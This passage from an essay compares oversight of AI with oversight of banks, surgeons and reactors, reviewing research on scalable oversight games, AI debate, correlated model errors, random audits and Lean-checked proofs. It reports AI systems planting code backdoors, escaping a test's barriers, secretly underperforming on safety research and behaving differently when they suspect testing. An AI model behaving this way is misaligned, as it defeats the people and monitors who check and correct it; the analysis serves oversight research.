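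*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who formally make the final decision may start to approve whatever the AI suggests. It also points out that the necessary knowledge is scattered. A developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses. Regulation usually assumes that whoever is responsible knows the risks and can control them, but with AI agents there may be no such person.

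### How oversight fails as the capability gap grows

These arrangements do not show how often a weaker overseer catches a stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between two kinds of AI player. A "Guard" tries to oversee, and a "Houdini" tries to get past it. The researchers had many models play both roles and gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's, then

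P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. Each 400-point lead for Houdini multiplies the odds against the Guard by ten:

| Houdini's lead in game rating | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

The same arithmetic shows how demanding reliable oversight is. A Guard that wins 99% of its games has to be about 800 points ahead.

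Skill at a particular game is different from general ability, which the researchers measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They propose that a model's game rating depends on its general rating, g, in three stages:

- Below a minimum g₁, the model cannot really play, and the game rating stays flat at a low value E₁.
- Between g₁ and a higher point g₂, the game rating rises in a straight line and equals E₁ + α × (g − g₁), where α is the number of game points gained per point of general ability.
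- Above g₂, the model has mastered the game and the rating is flat again.

They checked this with a simple counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can then force a win. Weak models did not find this strategy, better ones came closer to it, and once a model had found it, being more capable no longer helped.

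The researchers then used four games closer to real oversight. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
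| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player who is secretly against them | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that another model put in a program | Both sides improve, the planters faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

The debate figure of 51.7% shows almost no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The figures for the other games, 9 to 14%, are lower but do reflect some skill, since a player who acts at random almost never wins them.

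The estimates also cover nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. Overseeing a model 400 points more capable in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the Guard's initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Nesting therefore helps when the task already favours the overseer, but can lower the chance of success when it does not.

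### Gradient or threshold

In this model, oversight mostly weakens gradually rather than failing at a single version. If an overseer starts evenly matched with Houdini, and Houdini gains 100 game points with each new version, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%, 24%, 15% and then 9%. The decline could still be fast if new versions come every few months.

Danger can start to rise only once models reach a minimum ability. A model below that threshold cannot write a working backdoor, so tests would show no danger for a long time and then a steady rise. Something like this happened in Backdoor Code, where more capable models were better at planting flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to spot.

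The gradual decline is partly an assumption, however. The Elo formula is smooth, so it cannot produce a sudden collapse unless the ratings jump. For the 400-point estimates, Engels and colleagues also extended the sloped lines with no flat parts. The games are also simple, and the researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of studying models that had become deceptive. Many of the planted flaws would have been obvious to a person. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than today's. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but researchers could repeat the method on newer ones.

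Even a small failure rate matters when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of permanently escaping control, the chance that people are still in control after seven generations is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

### People judging debates between AI systems

Debate is the AI version of an adversarial hearing. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

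For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half sceptical of it. Each person judged whether a claim about the disease was true, went through three rounds of debate or advice, and then judged the claim again. They could ask questions, and the AI systems could cite reference sources. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 advice sessions.

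In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten less familiar scientific and technical subjects. About half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, played the debaters and the adviser.

| Experiment | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
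|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both experiments, people were right about 9 or 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after talking to one adviser. The debate group's accuracy rose more in the 2026 experiment, but it began below 50%, so it would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only confused people into guessing. Its final accuracy of 57.6% was only slightly better than guessing.

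The results for single advisers show why a confident expert is hard to oversee alone. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the person began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% still had the right answer at the end. In another 83 sessions, the adviser was right and the person began with the wrong answer. In those, 75% changed to the right one, so advisers were more persuasive when they were right.

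Among people who accepted the consensus on COVID-19, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with a single adviser. Among sceptics, the difference was about 5 points and was not statistically significant, partly because the adviser also helped them.

Combining several judges seems promising. Carro and colleagues got their best human results by counting votes and giving more weight to confident judges, although they calculated this from existing answers instead of running a new experiment. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of the judgements were that confident.

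### AI judges

People cannot read everything that thousands of AI agents write, so weaker AI models will have to do much of the judging. The evidence that debate helps them is mixed. In the 2026 experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while most of the other models did not change significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models had less room to improve than people did, because they already answered most questions correctly without debate.

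In other tests, researchers instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs, to see if debate would correct them. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following its instructions. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

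Panels of AI judges have the same weakness as human experts who were all trained the same way. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, whether or not they were right. But discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

Developers could also use debate to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Carro and colleagues review some early results. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted. Wells and colleagues found in the same year that it improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

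## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Writers on AI governance often draw lessons from nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this and sorts them into four groups. Three deal with the invention of the bomb, rivalry between states and international agreements. The newest group covers domestic safety rules, including how regulators oversee reactors, and is fairly optimistic that AI regulators can build on them. One of its proposals would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a preset limit.

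Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied how the UK regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They say there is no perfect analogy for AI, but find that the features that make it hard to regulate, such as its opacity and rapid change, are familiar from other sectors. In medicine, Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard want to oversee generative AI roughly as the profession oversees doctors. According to Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, the AI would sit certification exams, practise under experienced clinicians and recertify over time, and a national board might have the power to decertify it. Patel and Blumenthal argue that nobody could test every possible conversation before approving such a tool.

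Critics of the nuclear comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is also much harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that the comparison can supply useful concepts and warnings even where the two technologies differ. This is a good answer for someone looking for ideas, but it is less help to a regulator who wants to know whether a particular method would work, since that depends on the differences. There is also only one history of nuclear power, so nobody knows how it would have fared under other rules.

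Some politicians have objected to regulating AI early. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Smakman and Davies answer that regulators often cannot collect the evidence they need until a law lets them.

The medical proposal has a different weakness. An exam tests only a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because human skills tend to go together, but AI skills may not. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, a summary of work by the law professor Nicholson Price, describes a system that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it and failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease, a fault no examiner would think to check for in a human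 doctor.

### Incentives and penalties

Overseers of human experts constantly rely on interests they share with those experts. A reactor engineer, for example, also wants to avoid a meltdown and may live near the plant. When shared interests are not enough, overseers rely on the threat of punishment as well.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains why rewards and penalties are weaker with AI. Bonuses, fines and prison work because people want money and freedom. AI agents do not value either by default, so a court cannot deter one by threatening to take them away. Developers could try to train an agent to care about money, but it would then have a reason to put its own earnings ahead of its client's. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

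The law can still reach the people behind an AI system because, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out, there is always a human at the top of the chain who may be liable. A fine will make a company more careful if the company can control its system. Otherwise, the fine only compensates the victims, possibly years later.

Incentives did not control human experts very reliably in the earlier cases. German banks reported lower risks when this saved them capital, and the GMC struck off two of the doctors involved at Bristol only after the children had died. Kolt also argues that AI agents often do harm through incompetence, for example when a customer service agent misstates the company's policy in answer to an unfamiliar question. The threat of prison would not prevent such mistakes. But he was writing in January 2025, when there was limited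 evidence of AI systems pursuing aims of their own. The secret underperformance on safety research that OpenAI found in one model is harder to explain as incompetence.

### Second opinions from rival systems

The Lewis review of reactor risks worked because the regulator could hire experts who had no part in the original study. An overseer of AI can similarly use one company's model to check another's, but the two may make the same mistakes.

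*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Two models from companies with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. An overseer who looked for errors by comparing those two models' answers would have missed nearly all of these questions.

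An AI judge approves too many wrong answers when it shares the errors of the model it is judging. Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong, and the judge would also have got 10 of those 20 wrong. If the judge would have given the same wrong answer as the model in 60% of those 10 cases, it approves six wrong answers. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would approve about three.

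The study does not show that AI systems share more errors than human experts do, since people also fall for tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) does compare models with people. Spiro asked three rival models to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with what he gives as the usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

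The true difference is probably smaller, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If three forecasters each sensibly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, they will all have the same error however it lands. The human range also comes from earlier research, and both studies used models that are now old. Still, an overseer should not count three AI reviewers as three independent experts without testing how often they miss the same things.

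### A gap that can widen in months

The gap in expertise between a regulator and a human profession usually changes slowly, because both recruit from the same universities and people take years to train. There are exceptions, such as the mortgage securities that outgrew the rating agencies' models in less than a decade.

AI has moved faster. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had, for the first time, solved a fairly well-known mathematical problem. Six months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. The NRC can take a year to fill one seat on its advisory committee, and an overseer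 of AI that recruits at that pace may find that the gap it was hiring to close has already widened. Williams also notes that models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, so progress in one field is a poor guide to where else the gap is widening.

### Speed and copies

A slow response does more harm when the system being overseen works quickly. In the earlier CUSUM example, the alarm about a surgeon came after about 100 operations and 18 deaths. A surgeon who operates three times a week takes about eight months to reach that point, so it hardly matters if the hospital takes another day to act. An AI system that handles 1,000 cases an hour would reach the same point, with 18 failures, in six minutes. If people then took two and a half hours to stop it, as OpenAI's staff did in September, it would handle another 2,500 cases and fail in about 455 of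 them.

An automatic stop would prevent most of those failures, but false alarms would also come faster. The line that Steiner and colleagues drew for a heart surgery centre gives a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, which is every nine years at the centre but every ten hours for a system handling 1,000 cases an hour. A fast system can use a stricter test because the extra cases take little time. In the surgeon example, raising the line by nine points would make false alarms about 8,000 times rarer and delay a true alarm by roughly 300 cases, or 18 minutes at that rate.

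Flaws in an AI system can also be harder to detect when many hospitals use copies of it. Bristol's death rate stood out because 11 other centres did the same operations with better results. If all 12 had relied on the same AI system and it had a serious flaw, their death rates could have risen together and Bristol would have looked normal. An overseer could keep some hospitals on a different system for comparison, though this would be hard to defend if that system seemed worse. On the other hand, a developer that finds a flaw can correct every copy at once, whereas retraining a thousand surgeons takes years.

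### Behaving differently under test

The UK AI Security Institute found that advanced models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. This matters because an overseer cannot assume that they behave the same way when they don't suspect a test.

Banks and doctors also changed their behaviour when someone was measuring it, as German banks did with their default estimates and many surgeons did with very sick patients. The problem may be harder to detect in AI. Keeping up a misleading set of figures at a bank takes many employees, any of whom might reveal it, but a model can mislead without help, and every copy of it may behave in the same way.

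The best remedy is to check real work. Price recommends that experts audit random samples of what medical AI does in use. If a system cannot detect which cases will be audited, it cannot behave well only in those cases. Suppose it fails in 100 cases out of 10,000 and auditors examine a random 2%. They have an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. However, they find it only after the harm is done, and only if they can recognise it.

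### Rerunning the same case

A developer can give an AI system the same case 3,000 times, whereas a hospital can't have a surgeon repeat an operation on the same child under the same conditions. If the system never fails, its failure rate on that case is probably below 0.1%.

The overseer can also change one detail of an input at a time. If someone had changed only the background of the X-rays, the pneumonia system's answers would have shown what it relied on. Regulators could ask for much more of this kind of evidence. Price found that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2012 and 2020.

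But 3,000 successes on one case are weak evidence about a different one, and an update can change the system after it has passed its tests. Tests before release are also less useful when reviewers hurry. Smakman and Davies report that two-thirds of medicines approved through faster reviews generally work no better than the alternatives, and that these medicines have more safety problems. This may be partly because faster reviews attract more experimental drugs.

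Developers can also record everything a model writes and monitor its internal activity, which no examiner can do with a banker, but understanding that activity is harder. Smakman and Davies warn that a system's calculations can be too complex for anyone to explain clearly, and that developers often treat training data as a trade secret. An outside regulator may therefore see less of an AI system than a bank examiner sees of a bank.

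### Checking a proof without understanding it

In mathematics, an overseer can now be confident that an AI system's work is correct without following it. This requires a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel mechanically checks each step and rejects any that the rules do not allow.

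Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. One independent checking program took about 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had established:

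1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

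Only checking the statement requires a mathematician. The rest of the checking does not depend on how skilled Alpöge or Claude is, so this kind of oversight does not weaken as the capability gap grows.

The checking programs can have faults of their own. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that powerful AI models found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. In response, he wrote a checker with a formal proof of its reliability. He had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. Using several different checkers also helps, for the same reason that a reactor is safer with pumps of different makes.

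A more common danger is that the code proves something other than what the reader thinks. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warned that readers need to test AI-written code before relying on it. The same post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), estimated that for about 38 of 290 theorems the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but anyone who heard only that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily have thought it did.

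Mathematicians still cannot say what new ideas the Riemann proof contains, which is disappointing for mathematics but does not affect whether the proof is correct.

### Why values are different

Engineers can use the same method on software, for instance to prove that a program never opens a file it has no permission to open. It works less well on the physical world, because a proof depends on assumptions that may be false. A computer could verify every calculation about nuclear waste buried in salt, and the conclusion could still be wrong because of a false assumption about how salt behaves.

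Choices about values are harder still, because people have no agreed statement to check them against. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, but people do not agree on how much risk is acceptable or whose needs should come first. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two treatments. The first gives ten people an extra year of life each, and the second gives one young patient nine extra years. Someone who wants to add the most years of life will choose the first, while someone who thinks the young have a stronger claim may choose the second. A computer can verify that the health service applied either rule correctly but cannot prove which rule is right. Britain's medicines appraisal body, NICE, faces such choices constantly, and Smakman and Davies note that its method includes "social value judgements".

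A legislature could vote for a rule, and a machine could then check that an AI system follows it. This would work for simple prohibitions, but not on its own for broader goals. Kolt cites a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that people often leave something they care about out of an objective, and a capable system may then push that thing to an extreme. For example, an AI agent told to make an online shop profitable might cheat customers. Somebody would have to keep checking the results and correcting the rule.

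Laypeople can do this part of the work. But like the patient in *Montgomery*, they need honestly reported figures, and those may come from the AI system they are overseeing.

### Which methods carry over

| Method | Does it carry over to AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on the specialist's own risk estimates | Fails unless outsiders can repeat them | The developer gains from a low estimate |
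| Outside certifiers | With changes | Someone other than the developer should pay, and a new version needs a new certificate |
| The overseer's own experts | With changes | They need AI tools to keep up, and those tools may share the system's faults |
| Expert directors on the developer's board | With changes | They can follow the work, but need a duty to the public as well as to shareholders |
| Hearings and safety cases | With changes | The burden of proof still works, but a capable system can argue well for a false conclusion |
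| Counting failures | Yes for common failures, no for rare disasters | Reruns supply more data, but not about events that tests cannot reproduce |
| Comparing one specialist with others | Fails if they all use the same model | A shared flaw raises every failure rate together |
| Fixed limits and barriers | Yes, with more testing | They do not depend on understanding the system, but it may look for a way around them |
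| Stopping rules | With changes | The stop has to be automatic |
| Fines, lawsuits and loss of licence | Fails for the AI, carries over for its developer | Only people and companies have something to lose |
| Planting errors to test reviewers | Yes | It measures human and AI reviewers in the same way |
| Lay judgement about values | Yes | It depends on honest information, not on technical skill |
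| Warnings from colleagues | With changes | Fewer people may be close enough to notice a problem |

Fixed limits carry over well to AI, but an AI system can search for ways around them, which a pump in a cooling system cannot. The AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July found a way through their barriers. The earlier figure of one in a million for three barriers failing together assumed that they fail independently. But a system skilled enough to get through one barrier may be able to use the same skill on the others, so the real risk could be much closer to the one in 100 for a single barrier. Developers therefore need different kinds of barriers, and people who regularly try to break them.

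The supervised practice that Patel and Blumenthal propose would probably work for a limited period but not as a permanent safeguard. Chevon Rariy, a member of an FDA advisory committee on digital health, supports their general approach but told Craven that overstretched clinicians cannot audit everything an AI system produces. Price agrees that most clinicians lack the time or expertise for this. He would use a stricter and more realistic test of medical AI, which assumes that no doctor will catch its mistakes.

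An overseer's own experts cost money. Smakman and Davies describe British regulators losing staff to better-paid jobs in the industries they regulate. The government's fund to help regulators deal with AI was only £10 million. AI tools could make a small staff more productive, but Kolt points out that AI monitors are subject to the same risks as the systems they monitor.

Warnings from colleagues may be the hardest method of oversight to replace. At Bristol, an anaesthetist who was in the operating theatre gave the warning, and at Babcock & Wilcox, engineers who knew the reactor did. Overseers often ignored such warnings, but somebody had at least seen the danger. If AI agents take over the whole team's work, there may be no person in a position to see it.
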